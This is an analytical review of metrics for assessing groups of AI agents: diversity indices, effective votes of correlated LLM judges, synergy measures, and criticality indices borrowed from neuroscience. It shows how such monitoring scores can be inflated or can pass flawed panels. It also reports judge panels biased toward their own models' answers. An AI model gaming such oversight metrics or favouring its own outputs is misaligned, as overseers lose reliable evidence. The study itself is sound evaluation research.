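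Flechtner compared 407 people in twelve citizen assemblies with groups of five AI agents given the same topics. Both completed the surveys behind the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people's policy preferences differ about as much as their views of the issue do. The agents held a discussion in 1,320 of the 1,980 runs. In the other 660, they answered the survey twice without one, as a baseline. The human groups started with an average distance of 18.8 and the AI groups with about 6.5. The agents ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so five copies of one model were bound to answer much alike. This explains only part of the gap, because groups of different models reached only about 9.5.

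The direction of change is a bigger problem for using diversity as a score. In the human assemblies, the average distance fell by 1.2 during deliberation while the index rose by 0.099. In AI groups with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the distance rose by 0.26 and the index by only 0.029. An operator who treated a fall in diversity as a danger sign would have flagged the human assemblies, where the index rose more, and passed the AI groups.

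Flechtner also ran a pilot to see whether more diversity would help. The pilot grouped real citizens' answers into five viewpoints per topic, turned each into a persona, and gave each agent one persona. In 60 discussions on three topics, starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. Agents came to agree more on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas people's agreement on these topics had risen more for the policies than for the considerations.

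The pilot shows that a designer can raise this diversity score without improving the discussion. It is weaker evidence that AI agents can't integrate different views, because each agent was instructed to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the survey as well as the discussion, which may have discouraged changes of mind. The groups were also more extreme than the assemblies they imitated. On one topic, a viewpoint held by one citizen got one of the five agents, the same as a viewpoint held by 14 citizens.

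A distance score can also miss a change in who holds which view. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents different roles in a clinic and asked them to rate the importance of patients' waiting time, providers' idle time and overtime. Three rounds of deliberation could erase or reverse the differences between roles, while simply averaging the scores preserved them. If one agent's rating falls from 9 to 3 and another's rises from 3 to 9, the distance between them is still six, although each may have stopped representing its role.

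### The effective number of votes

The next measure starts from the agents' mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models voted separately on 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. For each model, Kohli wrote a list with a one for every error and a zero for every right answer, and then calculated the correlation between the lists of every two models. The average of these correlations, φ, goes into the same formula as for a crowd's correlated estimates:

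effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should share about four of them, which makes φ zero and gives two effective votes. If they share ten, φ is (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or 0.375, which gives 1.45 effective votes. If they share all 20, φ is one, which gives one effective vote, the same as a single judge.

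For the nine models, φ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies didn't ensure a low correlation. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation and reduced the effective votes to 1.94.

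Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the human majority, since the annotators disagreed on many of the sentence pairs. But Kohli found almost the same number, 1.99, on a set of comparisons between two responses, where the right answers were more definite.

The calculation explains why agreement can mislead. The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them, so about one unanimous answer in 11 was wrong. If the models had been just as accurate but independent, only about one in 5,000 would have been wrong. Unanimity was still useful for screening, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs on which the models disagreed.

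The effective number of votes is much less useful as a measure of quality. In Kohli's tests, it stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 while the panel's accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%. On three of the four question sets, the panel was less accurate than its best member. By contrast, *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual judge.

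In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared newer models on two sets of questions about which of two responses is better. The three strongest judges were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The ten open-weight judges were five smaller models, each with two prompts, and the mixed panel combined those five models with six commercial ones. Tied votes counted as wrong.

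| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority right, RewardBench | Effective votes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority right, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 3.75 | 60.3% | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, two panels with nearly the same number of effective votes differed in accuracy by 31 points, and the panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the panel with the most effective votes was the most accurate. Each set has only 300 to 400 questions, so gaps of two or three points could be chance, but the 31-point gap is too large for that. Three strong judges can share most of their mistakes and still be accurate as a panel, because each makes few mistakes.

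The number of effective votes can even rise as decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues kept the votes of their ten open-weight judges but reversed the answer key on up to 20% of another 2,000 questions. They picked the questions so that nearly all the reversed ones had a wrong majority, supported by judges biased towards the response in a certain position. The implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Among the questions on which at least three quarters of the judges agreed, the majority was right 90% of the time with 5% of the key reversed and 79% with 20% reversed. An average correlation can fall when one cluster of judges fails together and the rest do not, because judges inside the cluster then have less in common with those outside it. The test was artificial, so it shows that the score can fail in this way but not how often it does.

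An operator also can't calculate the number for one live discussion, because it describes the panel's record over many questions. It is better suited to checking how much evidence a set of votes provides. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating every judge's vote as independent made one set of responses look significantly better than another, while a test that counted each question once found no significant difference.

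### Synergy

High scores on the measures so far may mean only that the agents are unlike one another. Synergy is information about an outcome that the agents carry jointly and that no single agent carries alone, so it comes closer to what people mean by teamwork. For two agents, A and B, the information splits into four parts:

information from both = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

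Redundancy is information that either agent would provide without the other, while synergy is information that only the two together provide. Suppose two agents each choose left or right at random and succeed only if they choose differently. Seeing one choice leaves the chance of success at 50%, but seeing both shows whether they succeed, so the one bit of information is all synergy. If they always make the same choice and succeed only on the left, seeing either choice is enough to know the result, so the bit is all redundancy.

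Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) presents the most developed test of this kind. In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game. Each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's numbers or the size of the group, and after each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten propose the same number, the sum is a multiple of ten, so to reach a target of 53, some agents must propose higher numbers than others.

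One version of the test measures how well two agents' current guesses predict their next pair of guesses, and takes the synergy part of that information. The group's score is the median over all pairs. Another version looks at the group's error, which is the sum minus the target:

score = information that the current error gives about the next one − the total that the agents' guesses give about it one by one

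A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own future value better than the separate guesses do. However, if all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so a group with synergy can score below zero.

Short records can produce apparent synergy by chance, and agents reacting to the same feedback can produce it too. Riedl therefore compares the scores with those from data shuffled in two ways. One shuffle mixes up which agent made each guess, destroying any stable roles. The other shifts the agents' sequences of guesses in time, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks its alignment with the others. An operator can then see whether a score depends on lasting roles, on coordination in time, or on neither, which makes this test more rigorous than the other diversity measures.

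Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules of the game. In the second, they also had personas, and in the third, they had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The synergy scores were above chance in all three conditions. In the third, the agents also developed more distinct roles, and it was the only condition in which the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. Yet the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions.

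Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, and each increased the benefit of the other by about 27% on the scale of the statistical model. Riedl interprets redundancy as alignment on a shared goal and synergy as useful division of labour. This seems plausible for the guessing game, where the agents have to aim at the same target with different numbers. The result also means that the best-developed single number in this family can't predict performance without a second number. Riedl similarly writes that "no single measure does all four" of the jobs the framework's tests cover, which are to detect structure, explain it, locate it and check whether it is useful.

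The evidence for synergy in a single group was also weak. In the test based on the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups tested individually were significant at the usual 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The effect became clear only when Riedl pooled hundreds of groups, and an operator who wants to certify one discussion doesn't have hundreds of repetitions to pool.

Applying the method to deliberation would raise further problems. The agents in the game exchanged no messages or reasons, and the game was designed so that they had to behave differently from one another to succeed. In a debate, someone would first have to turn each message into a number or category. A three-round debate also has only two transitions between rounds, far too few to estimate how the present predicts the future.

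### A proposed optimum

Nicholls (2026), in *Fleet Divergence Parameter Ψ*, combines the two quantities into one score for groups of agents with different roles:

Ψ = synergy ÷ (synergy + redundancy)

Ψ runs from zero, when all the shared information is redundant, to one, when all of it is synergy. Nicholls calls groups below 0.4 "redundant" and those above 0.7 "fragmented", and found the best output near 0.588 (95% confidence interval 0.535 to 0.683). The data come from 92 hourly records of one live system with up to 21 agents. A curve that rises to a peak and then falls explained 42% of the variation in output quality, and the link between Ψ and quality remained after allowing for the number of agents.

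If that result held up, Ψ would be a strong candidate for screening, but its predictions for single hours would still be rough. Explaining 42% of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by only about a quarter, because the square root of the remaining 58% is 0.76.

The larger problem is that Nicholls used coordination messages as a proxy for synergy and the similarity of the agents' wording as a proxy for redundancy, without measuring either one. Agents can send many coordination messages without achieving anything jointly, and the bridge example shows that similar wording reveals little about what agents think. The paper also does not define output quality, so a reader can't tell whether its measure of quality partly counts the activity that raises Ψ.

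The position of the peak depends on the units of these stand-ins. If the message measure is 0.50 and the similarity measure is 0.35, Ψ is 0.588, exactly at the proposed optimum. If another operator scales messages so that the same activity by the same agents counts as 0.25, Ψ falls to 0.417, close to the "redundant" zone.

Even with proper measurements, a ratio would discard the absolute amounts of synergy and redundancy. Riedl found that groups in the guessing game did best when both were high, but Ψ can be the same when both are close to zero. For example, a group with 0.50 bits of synergy and 0.35 of redundancy has the same Ψ as a group with 0.05 and 0.035.

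The reported statistics also don't fit together. Nicholls compares Ψ with an older diversity measure and reports that adding Ψ to the older measure explains another 55.1% of the variation in quality, while adding the older measure to Ψ explains another 0.5%. Ψ alone would then have to explain at least 54.6%, but the curve based on Ψ explains 42.3%. The figures may come from different data or different methods, but Nicholls doesn't say so. Nicholls heads Cube Commons, which ran the research and lists the paper as a late-breaking submission to a 2026 conference on swarm intelligence. In the paper, Nicholls invites independent replication.

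There is little reason to expect an optimum from one task to apply to another. When ten agents check the same calculation, they should ideally all give the same answer, so most of the information they provide should be redundant. If each agent instead holds one page of a contract, the group needs to combine what they know, and the best balance probably lies much further towards synergy. The panels on RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF offer slight evidence of this, since the most accurate panel had the fewest effective votes on one dataset and the most on the other.

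Nicholls tested the curve on a single system, and Riedl lists the use of a single task as a limitation. To find a target value for a new task, an operator would have to score many discussions of that task, assess their quality independently, and fit the curve again. The new curve might peak at a different value or have no peak.

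## Brain recordings and the dispute over criticality

Neuroscientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether the brain works best at or near a critical point, where activity neither dies out at once nor spreads out of control. According to the critical-brain hypothesis, a healthy brain keeps itself there. Criticality indexes for AI agents use measurements borrowed from this field, and those measurements are still in dispute.

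### Avalanches in slices of rat brain

In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz published the experiment that made the hypothesis popular. They placed slices of rat brain on grids of electrodes, each of which picked up the combined activity of the neurons around it, and saw bursts of activity, called avalanches, separated by silence. According to *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain*, they measured an avalanche's size as the number of large voltage swings between two silent periods, and its duration as the number of consecutive time bins it spans.

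The sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2:

frequency of size s ∝ s^(−3/2)

An avalanche ten times as large is then about 32 times as rare, whether the comparison is between 3 and 30 events or between 6 and 60. Physicists call such a pattern scale-free or scale-invariant because it has no typical size. The durations seemed to follow a power law with an exponent of 2, and the branching ratio was close to one. Theory predicts all three values for a simple branching process at its critical point.

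In such a process with branching ratio m, the first event triggers m others on average, these trigger m² more, and so on, so for m below one the average avalanche has this size:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The time that activity lasts grows in a similar way. The last column of the table shows how long a fluctuation takes to fall to about 37% of its starting strength, assuming steps of two milliseconds.

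| Branching ratio m | Average avalanche size | Time activity lingers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 milliseconds |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 milliseconds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2 seconds |

Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average avalanche ten times as large. At m = 1 the average size is infinite, and above 1 some avalanches never end.

A power law over a short range of sizes is weak evidence that m equals one. If the number of events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, avalanches of exactly 60 events are 81% as common at m = 0.9 as at m = 1. Only much larger avalanches differ clearly in frequency, with those of exactly 1,000 events 0.5% as common at m = 0.9 as at m = 1. Beggs and Plenz used grids of up to 60 electrodes, and their power law extended to the size of each grid. A simple branching process at m = 0.9 would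 look much the same over that range, although defenders of the hypothesis count the power law's extent as support.

### What a network could gain

Beggs and Plenz argued that the critical point is best for transmitting information. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) summarise the reasoning in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*. When the branching ratio is low, a signal fades before it gets far, and when the ratio is high, so many neurons fire that their activity no longer shows where the signal started.

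Storage could benefit because activity lasts longer. A network at m = 0.9 loses almost all trace of an input within a tenth of a second, while one at m = 0.999 still holds part of it after two seconds. Models near the critical point also have the largest number of metastable states, patterns of activity that last for a while before giving way to others.

Dynamic range is the span of stimulus strengths that a network can tell apart. Researchers find the stimulus that produces 10% of the network's possible response and the one that produces 90%, and express their ratio in decibels:

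dynamic range = 10 × log₁₀ (stimulus at 90% ÷ stimulus at 10%)

If the network reaches 10% at two flashes per second and 90% at 2,000, the ratio of the two rates is 1,000 and the dynamic range is 30 decibels. Weak stimuli die out far below the critical point, while far above it even a weak stimulus sets off most of the network, so a strong one can add little. *Optimal Channel Efficiency in a Sensory Network* (2012) reports that Osame Kinouchi and Mauro Copelli found the widest dynamic range at the critical point of their model.

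### The case for a measure of brain health

Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and Woodrow Shew, a physicist at the University of Arkansas, make the most ambitious defence of criticality in a 2025 review in *Neuron*. They propose that development, learning and sleep all tune the brain toward criticality. The preprint, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, includes a meta-analysis of 143 datasets from work published between 2003 and 2024. It attributes the field's long controversy to "a simple methodological choice" unrelated to what the brain is doing.

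In an interview, *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Shew also says that earlier researchers should have asked how far the brain is from the critical point. They asked instead whether it is exactly at that point, and he says the answer to that is always no. Hengen compares this with body temperature. A healthy person may be at 98.7 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 98.6, but nobody concludes from this that the body doesn't regulate its temperature.

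If the two are right, distance from criticality should rise with fatigue and disease and fall with recovery. WashU's *A unified theory of the mind* reports several such results. Hengen and the physicist Ralf Wessel tracked brain activity over several weeks and found that being awake moves the brain away from criticality and sleep brings it back. With the neurologist David Holtzman, Hengen found that the build-up of tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, disrupts criticality. Hengen suggests that a brain scan might one day detect this disruption years before symptoms appear.

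In the interview, Hengen also described experiments on learning. In one, ferrets saw the same visual pattern for hours, and the further an animal's visual cortex had been from criticality beforehand, the less its neurons adapted. That distance explained 99% of the variation between animals. A fit this close is rare in biology, and other laboratories should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. In another, mice learned to hunt cockroaches in about a fifth of the usual time after a sleep treatment designed to strengthen criticality. Hengen did not reveal the method because a colleague had yet to publish it.

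Other groups have found links between criticality and ability or performance. In *Critical Dynamics in the Association Cortex Predict Higher Intelligence*, Cristian, Kooper and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 128 children and teenagers at rest. Their main index is one minus the correlation between the strength of a brain rhythm and the relative size of its slower fluctuations. A value of one indicates criticality. In regions that handle complex thought, participants with high IQs had values closer to one than those with low IQs. Sensory and motor regions showed no such link.

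This index isn't enough on its own, because a signal with no structure would also have a correlation near zero and so score close to one. Cristian and colleagues therefore calculate it only for signals that pass a separate test for long-lasting correlations.

*Criticality at work* (2024) relates a different index to task performance. Mice did a visual task while electrodes recorded neurons in their primary visual cortex. The analysis repeatedly simplifies the activity in each time window, keeping only its broadest patterns. After enough simplification, the activity of unrelated neurons follows a bell curve, whereas activity near a critical point still follows a curve with heavier tails. The mice performed better in windows with heavier tails.

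This is promising, but attention could explain both results, because an engaged mouse will tend to score better on the task and engagement also changes the index. *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (Cambrainha, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and found stronger signs of criticality in the visual cortex when mice worked for a reward than when they saw the same images without one.

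The evidence on disease is less consistent than the theory suggests. *Aberrant E-I Balance and Brain Criticality in Major Depressive Disorder* notes that some studies place depressed patients further from criticality than healthy people, while others imply they are closer. A clinician who treated closeness to criticality as a sign of health would reach opposite conclusions depending on the study.

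### Power laws without a critical point

Power laws can have many causes, so researchers looked for a stricter test. Scale-free avalanches have three exponents, one for size, one for duration, and one, γ, for how fast average size grows with duration. They should satisfy this relation:

(duration exponent − 1) ÷ (size exponent − 1) = γ

The values from the rat slices give (2 − 1) ÷ (1.5 − 1) = 2, so avalanches that last twice as long should be four times as large on average. Researchers fit the three exponents separately and check whether they satisfy the relation. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), Hengen calls this relation "the only true signature of criticality" so far and says the laboratory bases its measurements on it.

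Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, applied the test to two simulated systems that are not critical. One was a standard network model, and the other consisted of neurons that fire independently at a shared, randomly drifting rate. No neuron in the second system triggers another, so its true branching ratio is zero. All 32,000 fitted avalanche distributions passed as power laws, and many combinations of fitting ranges satisfied the exponent relation.

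They accept that these systems would fail the test in an infinitely large network and among the very largest avalanches, but real recordings include neither. They also counted a system as passing if a statistical test on 14 simulations found no significant difference between the two sides of the equation. This rule is lenient because small samples often miss real differences, but it is just as lenient when applied to a real brain.

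Morrell et al. (2023) offer a more general version of the same explanation. Neurons often respond to shared latent variables, which are influences that the experimenter does not record. An animal's level of arousal could be one. If a few such variables drive many neurons at once, the population can produce avalanches that look critical without anything tuning it to a critical point.

Sipling and colleagues propose another cause inside the network. Firing uses up energy and chemical messengers, which take between seconds and days to recover, so their levels reflect recent activity. In simulations they cite, power laws appeared whenever these resources recovered roughly 25 to 82 times more slowly than activity changed. Below that range, activity almost stopped, and above it, activity never ended. On this view, scale-free activity is a broad phase of its own, so the brain does not have to stay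 close to any boundary.

*Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* describes two controls that defenders can cite. The power law disappears when researchers shuffle the recorded activity in space and time, and when drugs disrupt communication between the neurons. The shuffling result rules out chance patterns in the separate signals, but it doesn't rule out a shared drive or slow resources, because shuffling would remove their effects too. The drug result is better evidence against a shared outside drive, since such a drive does not need neurons to communicate. It is not evidence against slow resources, because that explanation also relies on neurons affecting one another.

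Shew's definition of criticality requires activity to be scale-invariant and the system to be at a boundary where small changes in its settings alter its behaviour abruptly. Shew acknowledges that most analyses of recordings look at fluctuations over time and test only the first condition. To test the second, an experimenter has to change a setting and watch what happens. Clayton Haldeman and Beggs did this in 2005 with drugs that increased or reduced firing in brain tissue, and the avalanches departed from a power law in both cases.

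Sipling and colleagues want a wider version of that experiment, in which a drug gradually slows the energy supply of cultured neurons. If the neurons are near a critical point, the power law should soon be replaced by a distribution with few large avalanches. If slow resources are responsible for the power law, it should persist over a wide range of supply rates. No one has run this test yet, and the existing recordings are compatible with both accounts.

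The two sides also disagree about the benefits of criticality. Sipling and colleagues argue that studies of information processing show better performance alongside scale-free activity, which may not require a critical point. *Two views of the brain are reconciled by a unifying principle* supports the defenders with simple models whose boundaries are known exactly. In those models, mutual information, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another, is highest at the boundaries. But other measures of information can peak elsewhere. Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *25 years of criticality in neuroscience*, cite a model in which the flow of information from one part to another peaks below the critical point.

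### How the analysis changes the score

Researchers have to decide what counts as an event and when an avalanche ends before they can fit an exponent. An avalanche ends at the first empty time bin, so wider bins merge separate bursts. *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* reports that widening the bins more than 100-fold in recordings from inside human brains lowered the size exponent from about 3.1 to 1.3. An avalanche ten times as large is about 1,260 times as rare with the first exponent, but only 20 times as rare with the second.

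The distribution still followed a power law at every bin width, and the threshold for counting an event made little difference. The study took this stability as a sign that the brain is close to a critical state. *Sampling effects and measurement overlap can bias the inference of neuronal avalanches* (Pinheiro Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann, 2022) gives a different explanation. When electrodes that record the average activity of many neurons are close together, they pick up some of the same neurons, so a single neuron's activity shows up in several channels and looks like spreading activity.

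An earlier version, *A unified picture of neuronal avalanches* (Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann, 2019), simulates 160,000 neurons under a grid of 64 virtual electrodes, with the true branching ratio set to 0, 0.9, 0.98 or 0.999. When the electrodes averaged over many neurons, ratios of 0.9, 0.98 and 0.999 gave almost identical power laws with an exponent of 1.5. The spacing of the electrodes and the width of the time bins affected the results more than the network's true state did.

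| Electrode spacing | Time bin | How the network appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 micrometres | 4 milliseconds | Above the critical point |
| 250 micrometres | 4 milliseconds | Critical |
| 500 micrometres | 4 milliseconds | Below the critical point |
| 400 micrometres | 8 milliseconds | Critical |

The branching ratio estimated from the avalanches shifted in the same way, so it was not an independent check. Recordings of single neurons did distinguish the four settings, and only the network at 0.999 produced a power law.

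Newer indices have similar problems. *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (Erdi and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a study that applied the simplification method to a network whose behaviour never changed. The choice of time bins and the processing of the raw signal could heavily distort the exponents.

Hengen and Shew are right that negative findings are weak evidence against the hypothesis if a choice of method produced them. But the sensitivity to method in these results also means that a score depends on the analysis as well as the brain. A laboratory that keeps every setting fixed can compare its own scores before and after sleep, but it can't safely compare them with another laboratory's threshold.

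Fixed settings don't help when two indices disagree about the same recording. Hengen and Shew use one index based on avalanches and another, called D2, based on the whole record, including the silent periods. The two usually agree in awake animals. In deep sleep, when neurons fall silent at regular intervals, D2 moves away from criticality and the avalanche index does not. The indices also disagree about newborn ferrets, whose brains are silent for long stretches between bursts of activity. Shew thinks there are several types of criticality and that not all of them are good for every kind of computation. If so, somebody must decide which type counts as healthy.

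Cambrainha and colleagues found an even sharper conflict in mice when they compared the primary visual cortex, which receives information from the eyes, with areas that process that information further. The primary visual cortex was closest to criticality by two exponents, one for how variation grows as neurons are grouped together and one for how often the groups are silent. By a third exponent, for how much longer activity lingers in larger groups, an area at the other end of the processing chain was closest. The order of the areas would therefore reverse depending on which exponent was used to rank them.

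### Just below the critical point

Wilting and Priesemann think that the awake brain stays slightly below the critical point. They estimate the branching ratio from how quickly the correlation between a population's present and past activity fades, so they don't need to divide the recording into avalanches. Recording only a few neurons lowers this correlation by the same factor at every delay but doesn't change how fast it fades, so the method works with small samples. Across brain areas, species and tasks, they found ratios between 0.94 and 0.998. In the simple branching process, those two values correspond to average avalanches of about 17 and 500 events.

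Staying below the critical point has advantages. At the critical point, a network's responses to the same input vary enormously, and the network takes very long to settle before it is ready for the next input. High sensitivity helps a brain spot a faint movement, but the brain also needs reliable responses to recognise the same face twice. *Spike avalanches in vivo suggest a driven, slightly subcritical brain state* adds that staying below the critical point may provide a safety margin, since researchers have linked activity above it to epilepsy. A network with a branching ratio of 0.98 can also change its sensitivity greatly with a small adjustment, as the table of branching ratios shows.

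Shew reasonably replies that thousands of settings affect a brain, so the critical states form a large region rather than a single point, and the benefits fade gradually as the brain moves away from it. A ratio of 0.98 would then count as close. That narrows the dispute to whether the remaining gap is a small imperfection or a safety margin the brain needs. For an operator, a rise in the score from 0.98 to 0.999 is an improvement if the gap is an imperfection, but a warning if it is a safety margin.

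Wilting and Priesemann also conclude that neurons grown in a dish, without outside input, do reach the critical state. On their account, isolated tissue scores closer to criticality than the brain of an awake animal. Destexhe and Touboul raise a related objection to the study whose test they repeated. That study found the same exponents in cultured tissue, anaesthetised animals and awake animals. If such different states share a signature, it probably reveals little about how well any of them processes information. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), neurons in that study's freely moving mice spent most of their time away from the supposed critical point.

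### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Whether criticality helps also depends on the task. Benjamin Cramer, Viola Priesemann and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate neurons. Experimenters can move the chip's network towards or away from the critical point and then give it different tasks. In the interview with Middlebrooks, Hengen and Shew discuss the result as a limit on their own theory, because being near the critical point didn't help with very simple computations and might even be a disadvantage.

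Hengen describes a similar pattern in another kind of simulated network. Tuning the network to criticality helped when the task was about as hard as a network of that size could manage. Tuning was unnecessary for a trivial task and did nothing for one that was far too hard. A monitor that rewards closeness to the critical point would therefore have to account for how hard each question is for the group answering it.

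Hengen says that a rat's brain activity is far from critical when it presses a lever for the 25,000th time, and returns towards criticality when the rat walks away. Hengen's explanation is that a well-learned movement needs one fixed pattern, while an unpredictable world needs flexibility. On this account, the rat scores worst on the index while doing a task it has learned well. An AI agent that repeats a routine calculation correctly could also score poorly for this reason.

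### From the state of a brain to a correct answer

A criticality index could be a marker of a system's state. Evidence from sleep gives some support for this use, as does a study Erdi and Ribeiro describe, in which sedated children in intensive care tended to recover better if their brain signals were more complex. A marker does not have to cause what it indicates. If distance from criticality reliably rises with fatigue, it can help a doctor detect fatigue even if slow resources produce the whole effect.

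To show that criticality causes good performance, an experimenter has to change criticality while keeping everything else the same. The sleep treatment in mice doesn't meet this standard, because better sleep also affects memory, stress and attention. The chip comes closer, since its designers control the network directly. In that experiment, the effect of criticality depended on the task. An operator who pushes a group of AI agents towards a critical point because good groups tend to be near it would be relying on a causal link that nobody has established even in brains.

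A certificate requires evidence about individual answers. Cristian and colleagues recorded children at rest, so their index describes a child and not the child's answer to any one question. The collective intelligence factor has the same limitation, because it describes a team's general ability. *Criticality at work* comes closest to what an operator would need, because it follows performance in the same animals from one window of time to the next. But its index gives only one value per window, so if a mouse responds correctly to one image and wrongly to another within the same window, both responses get the same score.

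## Criticality measured in groups of AI agents

Researchers look for critical points in groups of AI agents in two ways. Some treat the agents like magnets and search for the setting at which the group changes from disorder to agreement. Others count the cascades that a single message sets off, much as Beggs and Plenz counted bursts of activity in slices of rat brain.

### Agents as magnets

An order parameter is a number for how aligned a system is. For agents that answer yes or no, it can be

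m = share answering yes − share answering no

An even split gives zero, and unanimity gives one or minus one. A control parameter is the setting an experimenter changes to move the system between order and disorder. In iron it is the physical temperature, and in language models it is usually the sampling temperature, which sets how random the output is.

Susceptibility measures how much the alignment fluctuates at a given setting. For N agents at temperature T, it is

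susceptibility = (N ÷ T) × (average of m² − square of the average size of m)

Suppose 100 agents run at a temperature of 0.5. If the size of m alternates between 0.85 and 0.95, the susceptibility is 0.5. If it alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, the susceptibility is 18. The swings are widest near a critical point, so the susceptibility peaks there.

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* places copies of one model on a square grid with up to 35 agents per side. A program picks an agent at random, tells it the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours, and asks, "What state would you like to have?" It repeats this until the group settles into a steady pattern. Susceptibility peaked for all three small open models in the study, at temperatures of about 0.2 for Phi4-mini, 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama 3.1 and 1.0 to 1.2 for Mistral.

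A gradual change can also produce a peak, so physicists check how the peak grows with the size of the system. At a true critical point, the peak's height grows as the grid's side length raised to a fixed exponent, which is the same for all systems of the same type. For the Ising model, the standard model of a two-dimensional magnet, the exponent is 1.75.

| Model | Exponent | Height of the peak when the side doubles |
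|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 | 2.0 times |
| Phi4-mini 3.8B | 1.75 | 3.4 times |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 | 4.0 times |

The exponents differ too much for the three groups to share one type of transition. Phi4-mini's exponent matches the magnet's exactly, but its agents hardly responded to their neighbours. Each agent followed its own preference for one of the two words, and that preference faded so quickly with rising temperature that the peak happened to grow at the same rate as the magnet's. An operator who knew only the exponent would have concluded that a group with almost no interaction was at a critical point.

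Mistral's exponent may come from the way the study pools its runs. Half of the runs swap the labels "yes" and "no" to cancel the models' preference for one word. At a temperature of 1.2, Mistral was almost unanimous in one half, but the size of m was only about 0.5 in the other. On a 35-by-35 grid, that gap would give a pooled susceptibility of about 64 even if neither half fluctuated, compared with the reported peak of about 80. The gap's contribution grows with the number of agents, which gives an exponent of two. The study attributes the exponent to ordinary random fluctuations in a strongly biased group, but the fluctuations of independent agents average out in larger groups, so the peak would not grow with group size.

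The exponents also depended on whether the grid had an even or odd number of agents per side, so the study reports results only for even grids. The brain recordings have a similar problem, since their results also depend on the method.

The peak's position is still useful because it marks the temperature at which a group is easiest to tip from one state to the other. The study suggests that a human overseer could steer the group most effectively at that temperature. A mistaken agent could also steer it most effectively there. The experiment can't show whether a group near the peak reasons better or worse, because the agents only said which state they preferred and there was no correct choice.

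### A threshold for conformity

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies the magnet model to debates in which agents read one another's answers. With two options, the model predicts the next round's alignment from the current one:

next m = tanh((conformity × agents read × m + bias) ÷ temperature)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between minus one and one. The group's behaviour changes when the ratio of conformity times the number of agents read to temperature rises above one. Suppose there is no bias and the group starts with a 55 to 45 split, so m is 0.1. If the ratio is 0.5, the lead roughly halves in every round. If it is 2, m grows over five rounds to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, by which point 97% of the agents give the same answer. When the ratio is above one, even a small shared bias can decide which answer the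 group settles on.

The threshold is sharp only in very large groups. In debates, which typically have three to ten agents, chance makes the transition gradual. A small debate therefore has no exact critical point, although an operator could still ask whether it lies on the ordered or disordered side.

Okawa also ran debates on two tasks with measurable results. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000 and revised their portfolios over seven rounds. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared an answer written by GPT-3.5 with one written by GPT-4 and judged which was better. At temperatures below 0.5, the groups quickly settled on a biased choice, such as a portfolio heavy in US shares or a preference for GPT-3.5's own answers, and they performed worse. Groups that mixed agents with different temperatures were less biased and performed better than groups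 at a single temperature.

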